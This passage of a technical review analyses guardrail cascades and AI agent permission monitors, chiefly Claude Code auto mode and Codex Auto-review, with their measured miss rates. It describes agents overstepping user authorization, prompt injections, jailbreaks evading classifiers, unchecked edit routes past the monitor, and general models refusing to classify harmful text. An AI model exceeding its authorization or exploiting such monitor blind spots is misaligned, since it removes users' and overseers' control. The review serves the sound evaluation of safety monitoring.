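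Pona and colleagues tested this with probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as the expert. When up to 35% of items could go to the expert, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with a rule that always sends the most uncertain items. The difference grew to 6.6 points with a weak expert that was usually worse than the probe. With this expert, the new method sent only about 35% of items even when it could send 80%, while the older rule always sent as many as the limit allowed.

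The safety target was an accuracy of at least 80%. In 500 random splits of the data, the method missed this target 5.6% of the time. A simpler procedure, which accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data, missed it 43.6% of the time. However, the method found an acceptable threshold in only 66% of the splits, and it then sent 45% of items to the expert, compared with 21% for the simpler procedure.

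These escalation rates are far above Anthropic's 5.5%, partly because half the items in each dataset were positive and the label was whether a conversation was high-stakes, not whether it broke a rule. Accuracy is also a poor target when unsafe items are rare. The method allows other loss functions, so an operator could set a limit on missed attacks, but would need enough labelled attacks to test that limit. As with DreamGuard's false-alert rate, the guarantee holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration data.

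### When the traffic changes

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade called GuardChain on jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources. GuardChain runs mostly on ordinary processors (CPUs), which are cheaper to rent than the graphics processors (GPUs) that most guard models need. It first checks the prompt against a list of text patterns. LightGBM, a classifier made of decision trees, then scores the prompt from its word and character frequencies. If the score is within 0.15 of 0.5, the prompt goes to Mamba, a language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a GPU. The width of this margin determines the escalation rate, which is the share of prompts sent to Mamba.

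When prompts came from the same sources as the training data, only 1.9% reached Mamba, but GuardChain's F1 was 0.911, below LightGBM alone (0.968) and Mamba alone (0.960). The text patterns seem to have caused the drop, since adding them to LightGBM without Mamba lowered F1 to 0.909. They classified about 18% of the prompts, and no later stage could correct their mistakes. GuardChain was also slower than Mamba alone, at 33 milliseconds against 24, because LightGBM takes 49 milliseconds per prompt. A simpler CPU classifier was nearly as accurate, took 3.4 milliseconds, and would have been a better first stage for this traffic.

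Majhi and colleagues then trained the CPU classifiers on four sources of jailbreaks and tested the cascade on five others. LightGBM labelled 72% of the new attacks harmless. The escalation rate rose to 20.3%, and Mamba caught 397 of the 3,196 attacks after LightGBM had missed them. About 60% still got through, mostly because LightGBM labelled them harmless with high confidence and so did not escalate them. A classifier based on word frequencies gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so it scores an unfamiliar attack as harmless rather than uncertain. Widening the escalation margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 on the new sources and made almost no difference on the familiar ones.

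Mamba alone had an F1 of 0.981 on the new attacks, but this overstates how well it separates attacks from harmless prompts, so it doesn't show that the first stage held back a nearly perfect second stage. The test set was 97% attacks, so flagging everything would have scored 0.985, and Mamba's precision and accuracy imply that it flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. Its training data may also have included these sources, because all the tests used the same trained copy. Gemma-2B, another language model in the comparison, scored 0.795 when its training excluded the new sources and 0.997 when it included them.

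The saving on this traffic is also smaller than reported. Majhi and colleagues put GuardChain's cost at $3.58 per million requests, against $6.80 for Mamba alone. They count the cost of either LightGBM or Mamba for each prompt, but an escalated prompt uses both. The cascade formula gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, so Mamba alone costs 1.6 times as much as the cascade, not 1.9 times.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how such comparisons fail under distribution shift, when the test data differ in kind from the training data. It studies safety routers, which choose which model should answer a request, so its results apply to guardrail cascades only by analogy. One result is directly relevant to any lightweight first stage that reads the request. A classifier that read only the request text predicted whether a model's answer would be harmful, with an AUROC of 0.86 on requests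 from familiar categories and 0.65 when whole categories were held out of training.

Bhatti and Vaddina mainly study the baseline used to judge routers. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and some pick that model using the test results, which no operator could do in advance. On HELM Safety, a benchmark with results for 44 models, this hindsight lowered the baseline's rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when the test requests were a random sample, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories were held out. This made routers look worse than they were, but even against a fairly chosen baseline, the typical router gained nothing because it sent every request to the same model. The effect isn't universal, as only three of the seven safety datasets they tested met their preregistered criterion.

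Bhatti and Vaddina also tested 96 cascades in which a cheap model passes some requests to a better one. Sixteen did less harm than fixed choices made on the training data for the same planned budget, but by at most half a percentage point, and six of these cost more in practice. Thirteen of the 16 kept the system as useful as before, and in 12 of those they attribute the saving to the cheap model itself, not to escalation. A guardrail cascade should likewise be compared with its own first stage. GuardChain would have failed that comparison on familiar traffic, where LightGBM alone did better than the whole pipeline.

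## Claude Code auto mode: a fast verdict, then reasoning

Auto mode, a permission setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a cascade that uses one model for both stages. The model first answers yes or no in a single token, then writes out its reasoning only for the actions it flags.

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Without auto mode, the developer can approve each step by hand, set up a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what programs can reach) or switch off permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading what they approve. But agents sometimes go beyond what the user allowed while trying to do the task, which Anthropic calls being overeager. At Anthropic, one agent deleted remote code branches after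 misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic launched auto mode in early 2026 and tuned it to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, though it may also stop an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions.

### Three tiers

Claude Code sorts each action into one of three tiers:

- Tier 1 is for tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and for actions that the user's own settings always allow.
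- Tier 2 is for edits to files inside the project folder.
- Tier 3 is for everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project and handing work to a subagent.

Only tier 3 actions go to the classifier. Actions in the other two tiers run without a model call. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review them through version control. Anthropic says most actions never reach the classifier, but it doesn't publish the share.

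A user's own settings could let dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands of almost half of these users bypass the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter.

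### One prompt, two instructions

At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model. Most of its prompt is a fixed template that explains how to work out what an action would do and whether the user authorized it. An operator can edit three parts: the list of trusted places (by default only the current code repository), the rules on what to block (more than twenty by default) and the exceptions. Under the template, the model should judge an action by its effects rather than its wording, treat a chain of commands as one action, and judge the script itself if the agent writes one and then runs it. The model should also interpret permission narrowly. For example, a request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act.

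The two stages use the same prompt except for the final instruction. In the fast stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and to answer with one token. If the model allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the prompt again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs.

Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, the reasoning stage can reuse the fast stage's cached intermediate results for almost all of its input, so most of its compute goes to writing the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning takes 200 tokens and the fast stage sends on 8.5% of actions. The average check then writes 1 + 0.085 × 200 = 18 tokens, compared with 200 if the model always reasoned. The fast stage still runs a large model on a long prompt for every tier 3 action, so it uses far more compute than a probe.

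### What the classifier does not see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, so the agent can't get an action approved by claiming, for instance, that the user had agreed earlier. It also removes tool results, so instructions hidden in a web page never reach the classifier. If the agent follows a page's instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives only the attempt to send it, which is enough reason to block it.

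The agent still reads the page, so a separate screening step scans tool results first and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. The classifier also checks each task that an agent hands to a subagent, because inside the subagent the task would look like a request from the user.

Without the tool results, the classifier lacks the context to judge some actions. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because, in its own tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

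By August, the classifier also received some facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This seems a sensible compromise, since it gives the classifier some of the context it lacked without exposing it to everything the agent has read.

### The launch figures, stage by stage

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to an outsider (exfiltration). The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

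| | Safe calls blocked (n = 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Exfiltration attempts missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of flagged items that the reasoning stage still blocks | 4.7% | 89% | 96% |

Out of 10,000 safe calls, the fast stage flags 850, and the reasoning stage keeps 40 of those flags (4.7%). The fast stage flags 93.4% of overeager actions and the complete system blocks 83%, so the reasoning stage keeps 89% of those flags (83/93.4).

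The reasoning stage clears harmless actions very well but causes most of the misses. Of the 17 percentage points of misses, 6.6 come from the fast stage and 10.4 from the reasoning stage. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the model had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, the model took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Reasoning may encourage this mistake by letting the model construct an argument for consent, which it can't do in the fast stage's one-token answer. But the fast stage also has a stricter instruction, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

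Adding the second stage lowers recall but raises precision sharply. If 1% of classified calls were dangerous, precision would be about 10% for the fast stage alone and about 68% for both stages together.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. It corresponds to about nine misses, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. (The fast stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so the rates are probably averages over several runs.) The true rate may be towards the upper end of that interval, because Anthropic tuned the fast stage on these same actions and used them to decide what the classifier should see. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder for a classifier to detect too.

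### What a false block costs

With an FPR of 0.4%, the chance of a false block grows with the number of checks in a session. If a session has 200 classified calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 calls include those that the first two tiers allow. If they do, the FPR per classified call is higher than 0.4%, and so is the chance of a false block.

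When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it as an ordinary tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". After a false block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, whereas false blocks would be a serious problem if each one ended the session or waited for a person. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

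These limits would be impractical if the fast stage decided alone. At an FPR of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 classified calls on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Three false blocks in a row should almost never happen if errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first.

A count of refusals, like a flag rate, can't show whether they were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 classified calls each would include a refusal even if the agents never tried anything dangerous.

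### A stress test in which auto mode missed 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each kind, they varied how explicit the request was, how many items it might cover and whether it concerned a test system or a live one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with imitation tools.

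The ground truth follows a fixed rule that the user has authorized exactly the items matching the ticket number, owner and system named in the request. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the user's own job with that number, but not a colleague's. Claude Opus labelled each action that changed something as safe or unsafe by comparing the action's targets with the authorized items. A human annotator checked 50 labels and agreed with 44. If all six disputed labels were wrong, the false negative rate would change by less than 1.5 percentage points.

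| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | False negative rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Edits inside the project (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The interval for the overall false negative rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, so chance can't explain the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap arises because 36.8% of the actions were tier 2 edits that the classifier never received. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files. Claude Code allowed these edits because they were inside the project.

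Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3%. The main reason is the kind of unsafe action involved. Most people would notice an agent uploading a login token, but in the stress test the right job and the wrong job have almost the same name. The information about who owns which job is in the tool results, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input, so more reasoning can't recover it. The classifier was also worse at catching actions with a single wrong target than actions with many, which fits a model that reacts to alarming commands and can't check names against a list. Ji and colleagues report false negative rates of 94.4% for requests that named one item and 77.6% for the broadest requests. The two intervals overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although the paper describes them as not overlapping, and part of the trend comes from the mix of tasks.

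The two false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 10,000 calls were ordinary work, whereas the safe actions in the stress test were authorized deletions, cancellations and restarts, which look risky. The stress test's FPR rose from 9.2% on test systems to 34.8% on live ones. Some of the blocks counted as false positives may follow Anthropic's policy. The fixed rule treats a remark that a job "could use attention" as authorization to cancel it, but under auto mode's template the model should not read a hint as an instruction.

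Both sets of figures can therefore be right, as Ji and colleagues also point out, and they warn against applying their rates to ordinary traffic. One kind of task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of their 115 misses, and without it the false negative rate would be 64%. But the stress test does show that the 17% rate depends on the agents' tasks as well as the classifier. A team whose agents mostly write code may see a rate close to 17%, while a team whose agents manage shared jobs and storage should expect a much higher one.

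Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. With it, the agent safely completed 32.8% of the 128 requests, compared with 29.7% when permission checks were off, a difference of four requests.

### Commands that hide what they do

Even when an action reaches the classifier, its effect may not be visible. The command `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. If the agent didn't write that file, the tool calls don't include its contents. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) gives the example of a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package with a harmless name. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this.

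In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the models Anthropic uses.

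With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and approving model. Caper runs each command in an isolated container and gives the model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 6.9%, and false blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks whose dangers are less artificial, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

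A stricter classifier would not have closed this gap. In the researchers' own test software, the same model without the report allowed harm in only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network. A tool that causes harm only outside the container could still get past Caper.

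### Is auto mode better than a person clicking "approve"?

In August 2026, Anthropic published its reasons for making auto mode the default. It ran, commissioned or took part in every study it describes.

The largest study involved 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the software changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

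These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and adding a tester's judgment to auto mode's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. But the design probably exaggerates the gap. The testers had nothing to lose, and a developer working on a live database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is judging consent. The study gives no FPR, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% is less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests. Willison finds it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

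Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't publish how often each mode's sessions are flagged, so these figures don't show which mode has more of this kind of harm across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, it would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.072% of all auto mode sessions against 0.063% of all manual ones). Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

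Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, and then Apollo tested it again with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that total includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence. Anthropic doesn't report whether the false positive rate rose, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

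How good auto mode needs to be depends on what it replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for the people running them almost any recall is an improvement. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

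### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but a sandbox takes the place of the fast stage. Codex can edit project files and run local commands inside the sandbox without any check. For anything beyond that, such as using the network, a second agent decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the tool results as well as the user's messages, and can look things up itself. It could therefore check who owns a job before Codex cancels it, but text from an attacker can also reach it.

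OpenAI has published error figures in Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of those 720. The reviewer refused seven, and Codex found a safer way in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

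The reviewer, GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false positive rate only if the users were right to approve those requests, which is doubtful when they approve almost everything. OpenAI also reports a 99.93% approval rate, but that figure includes all the actions that no reviewer saw.

The recall figures all come from synthetic or existing test cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections (instructions hidden in content the agent reads). The prompt injection figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter. They don't give the number of test cases, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. Auto-review's 90.3% isn't directly comparable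 with auto mode's 83%, which Anthropic measured on real actions. Auto-review's rates also cover only actions that reach the reviewer. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks would happen inside its sandbox.

Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran the one direct comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. It tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The test can't be used to calculate a similar figure for auto mode, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission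 checks off. As Anthropic acknowledges, the test mainly compares the underlying models. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

### Who pays for the checks

Neither company publishes the cost or delay of an average check. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned only that token use, cost and latency might rise slightly. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens. API and enterprise customers still had to pay, but Anthropic planned to end those charges within about a month.

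Auto mode was to become the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week. Administrators of enterprise accounts would get an email before the change reached them. As the default spreads, Anthropic has to pay for far more checks, so it has a strong reason to keep most of them in the fast stage.

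When users sign in with a ChatGPT account, OpenAI doesn't charge for Auto-review either, and the checks don't count towards their usage limits. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer describes a workspace with 12,092 model turns in a month, in which the reviewer took far more turns than the models the team had chosen. One complaint without details is weak evidence, but such heavy use would be hard to predict from OpenAI's snapshot, in which 7.2% of actions needed a review.

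## Guards that reason or predict before deciding

Claude Code's auto mode writes out its reasoning only for flagged actions. Other guards reason about every item, or predict an action's consequences before judging it. This always adds delay or expense. In the best-controlled tests, it improves accuracy only slightly on average, and most of the gain comes from a minority of difficult cases.

A model writes its output one token at a time, so a guard that first writes 250 tokens of reasoning needs at least 250 steps before it decides, while one that only answers "unsafe" can stop after a few. Better hardware and larger batches make those steps faster or cheaper, but the steps still have to run in order.

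### GuardReasoner: a rationale for every verdict

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained open guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reason before they answer. Each model predicts whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request.

The researchers trained the guard in two stages. First, they gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with their correct labels and had it write out the reasoning for each, about 460,000 steps in total. The guard learned to imitate this reasoning, though GPT-4o had been justifying answers it already knew rather than working them out. In the second stage, the guard answered each example several times, and the researchers kept the borderline cases, which it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then trained it to prefer right answers to wrong ones, giving up to 20%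 more weight to examples it usually got wrong.

The 8B model's average F1 over the three tasks was 84.1%. Much of the 20.8-point lead over Llama Guard 3 highlighted in the abstract comes from detecting refusals, which Llama Guard isn't built for. WildGuard, a 7B model and the best of the guards that do all three tasks without reasoning, reached 82.0%, about two points lower. The abstract also gives a lead of 5.74 points over GPT-4o prompted to reason, but the averages in the paper give 5.47, so two digits were probably swapped.

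A better test of reasoning is to train the same base model on the same examples without rationales. At 8B, this control scored 67.5% and GuardReasoner scored 84.0%. However, another control, trained on only one of the four datasets, scored 78.9%, so something probably went wrong when the researchers mixed the datasets. This makes 5.1 points a safer estimate of the gain from reasoning than 16.5. Asking general models to reason raised F1 from 73.7% to 78.6% for GPT-4o, but only from 79.6% to 79.9% for GPT-4.

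The three GuardReasoner models generated 254 to 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 to 20 for the controls. On one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, the 8B model took 35.77 milliseconds per query and its control took 13.87. Fifteen times as many tokens took only 2.6 times as long, which suggests that these times don't measure how long a user waits.

Rationales can help people check a guard's verdict, but they may also sway their judgement. Liu, Gao and colleagues showed three annotators the guard's predictions and explanations and asked them to relabel items it had apparently got wrong. With the corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than one percentage point. As in HaloGuard's audit, rechecking only one guard's apparent errors favours that guard.

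### When the judge refuses to judge

A general-purpose model may refuse to classify harmful text because the text triggers the model's safety training. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that this happened often with the models they accessed through an API.

| Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.9% |

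The paper scored every refusal as a verdict of "harmful", or as "refused" in the refusal-detection task. A refusal therefore counts as a correct detection when the text is harmful, even though the model gave no explicit verdict, and as a false alarm when the text is harmless. If a model refused to judge 20% of the harmless items, its FPR would be at least 20%, however well it judged the rest. The paper doesn't split the refusals between harmful and harmless items, so it isn't clear how much they lowered the general models' F1 scores.

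Counting refusals as blocks is reasonable if the operator's software would also block refused items. If the operator instead sends them to another guard, the published scores would be a poor guide. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may have quite different rates. Anyone using a general model as a guard should measure its refusal rate separately on safe and unsafe items.

### RealGuard: reasoning without words

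In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefit of reasoning without having the model write it out. Normally, a language model computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers), uses it to choose a token, and takes that token as its next input. RealGuard skips the token and feeds the hidden state back in directly. The developers call this latent reasoning.

Training starts from the finished GuardReasoner models and has three stages. Each stage replaces the written rationale for one more of the three verdicts with a latent state. At run time, the guard estimates the probability that it has reasoned enough after every latent step. It stops when that probability passes 70%, or after six steps. The 8B version averages 1.6 steps, then writes about 15 tokens to give its verdicts.

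At 8B, F1 on user requests was 82.82%, compared with 80.98% for GuardReasoner, and the time per input fell from 792 milliseconds to 56.83 milliseconds. Recall was slightly lower (88.3% against 89.6%), so the higher F1 came from fewer false alarms. The mean F1 over all three tasks rose by about one point. All three training runs beat GuardReasoner, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck in training.

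On adversarial prompts, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, did better than RealGuard at two of the three model sizes. Its F1 was 92.0% at 1B and 93.6% at 8B, compared with 89.2% and 92.6% for RealGuard. The two were practically equal at 3B, the only one of these comparisons that the paper's discussion mentions. Written reasoning may help with attacks disguised as stories or exercises because it spells out the disguise.

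RealGuard can still provide an explanation on request. A separate 1B model, the audit decoder, reads the conversation and the guard's latent states and writes a short explanation in about 245 milliseconds. For the 8B guard, a language model judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, compared with 83.8% for a decoder that read only the conversation. The explanations are therefore based mostly on the conversation text, not on the guard's latent states. In one failure, a user asked whether "digoxen" is fatal and the assistant said no. The guard wrongly classified the reply as harmless, and the decoder wrote a fluent justification for that classification.

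### Why the same model takes 36 or 792 milliseconds

GuardReasoner-8B takes 35.77 milliseconds per query in its own paper and 792 milliseconds in RealGuard's, a 22-fold difference. Nearly all of the difference comes from generation speed, which was about 7,300 tokens a second in the first test and 360 in the second. The outputs were also about 10% longer in the second test.

One query running alone could not produce 7,300 tokens a second, so the 35.77 milliseconds must be the total time divided by the number of queries. It therefore measures the processor time each check uses rather than the wait for a verdict. An 8B model in the usual 16-bit format takes up 16 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it for every step. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so a step takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, and 260 steps take at least 1.2 seconds. To average 35.77 milliseconds per query,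 at least 35 queries must have been running together.

RealGuard's developers measured the time per input in batches of eight. They too probably divided the total time by eight to get 792 milliseconds, so each input would have waited about 6.3 seconds. If the whole batch had taken only 792 milliseconds, each step would have lasted 2.8 milliseconds, which is faster than an H100 can read the model. With a 6.3-second batch, a step lasts about 22 milliseconds. At that speed, running 160 queries together would produce the first paper's 7,300 tokens a second, and vLLM, the serving software used there, can handle that many queries at once.

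Larger batches could therefore explain the whole gap, but a faster processor or better software could also explain part of it. The papers don't show how much each contributed, because *GuardReasoner* gives no batch size and *REALGUARD* names neither the processor nor the serving software. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* wrote about as many tokens and took even longer, around 10 seconds.

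These conditions also change how much time RealGuard saves. In its developers' tests, each additional output token added about 2.7 milliseconds per input, so removing the rationale made the guard 14 times faster. On GuardReasoner's well-filled server, an additional token added only 0.09 milliseconds. Removing the rationale there would probably cut processor time by a factor of two or three. A user waiting for one verdict would still notice a large difference, because the guard would take about 16 consecutive steps instead of about 285.

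Small differences between these timings are unreliable. A version of the 8B guard with no latent steps took 67.70 milliseconds, longer than RealGuard, even though it did slightly less computation. RealGuard was less than two milliseconds faster than CoLaGuard, another latent-reasoning guard, which is well within that noise.

### How much the rationale adds

GuardReasoner's accuracy might come from the rationales it writes at run time, or only from having learned from rationales in training. To help separate these two explanations, Liu, Li and colleagues gave copies of GuardReasoner equal amounts of further training and changed only what the model produced before its verdict.

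| Size | Nothing (mean F1) | Written rationale (mean F1) | Latent steps (mean F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| 3B | 83.0% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| 8B | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Writing the rationale changed GuardReasoner's mean F1 by between −0.2 and +0.7 points, so most of its advantage over the controls in its own paper seems to come from training, which is done only once. For the 8B model, writing the rationale took nearly 12 times as long as answering immediately.

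The averages combine tasks on which the written rationale had different effects. It improved refusal detection by one to two points at every model size. On user requests, it made almost no difference at 1B and lowered F1 by about a point at 3B and 8B. To recognize a refusal, the guard has to compare the reply with the request, and writing out that comparison may help. A harmful request is usually clear from its wording, so a rationale may add little.

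The latent steps added 1.2 to 2.1 points over answering immediately and took almost no extra time. It is hard to know what one or two such steps compute. They may work as reasoning, or the staged training may teach the model better, since removing the stages lowered performance by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Other guards in the same comparison also did well without reasoning first. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, which gives its verdict before its explanation, had an F1 of 80.2% on requests, less than a point below GuardReasoner, and took 33.8 milliseconds. Changing which categories count as unsafe affected the errors far more than adding a rationale did. With its "controversial" category counted as safe, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B reached an F1 of 83.7% in 54 milliseconds, but its recall was only 78.3%, ten points below RealGuard's. Counting that category as unsafe raised its recall to 94.6% and lowered its F1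 to 76.6%.

### AdaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning as a setting

Reasoning should help more with custom policies, because the guard has to interpret rules it has never seen. *AdaGuard*, from researchers at Capital One, describes a 4B guard that reads a list of policies and the user's input, then gives a verdict on each policy. An operator can turn reasoning off, turn it on for every policy, or let the guard decide which policies to reason about.

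The developers compared it with DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two other guards with adjustable reasoning. DynaGuard also accepts custom policies, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is an open-weight model that reasons about a written policy with low, medium or high effort. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for violations and for compliant items, over five safety benchmarks and a new set of custom policies. All tests ran on four A100 processors.

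| Guard | Reasoning | F1 | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | off | 83.3% | 58 | 2.3 |
| | on | 83.9% | 151 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | low | 90.5% | 199 | 8.1 |
| | medium | 90.0% | 570 | 22.1 |
| | high | 82.0% | 1,600 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard | off | 89.3% | 116 | 2.6 |
| | chosen by the guard | 90.3% | 669 | 7.5 |
| | on | 89.7% | 1,069 | 11.6 |

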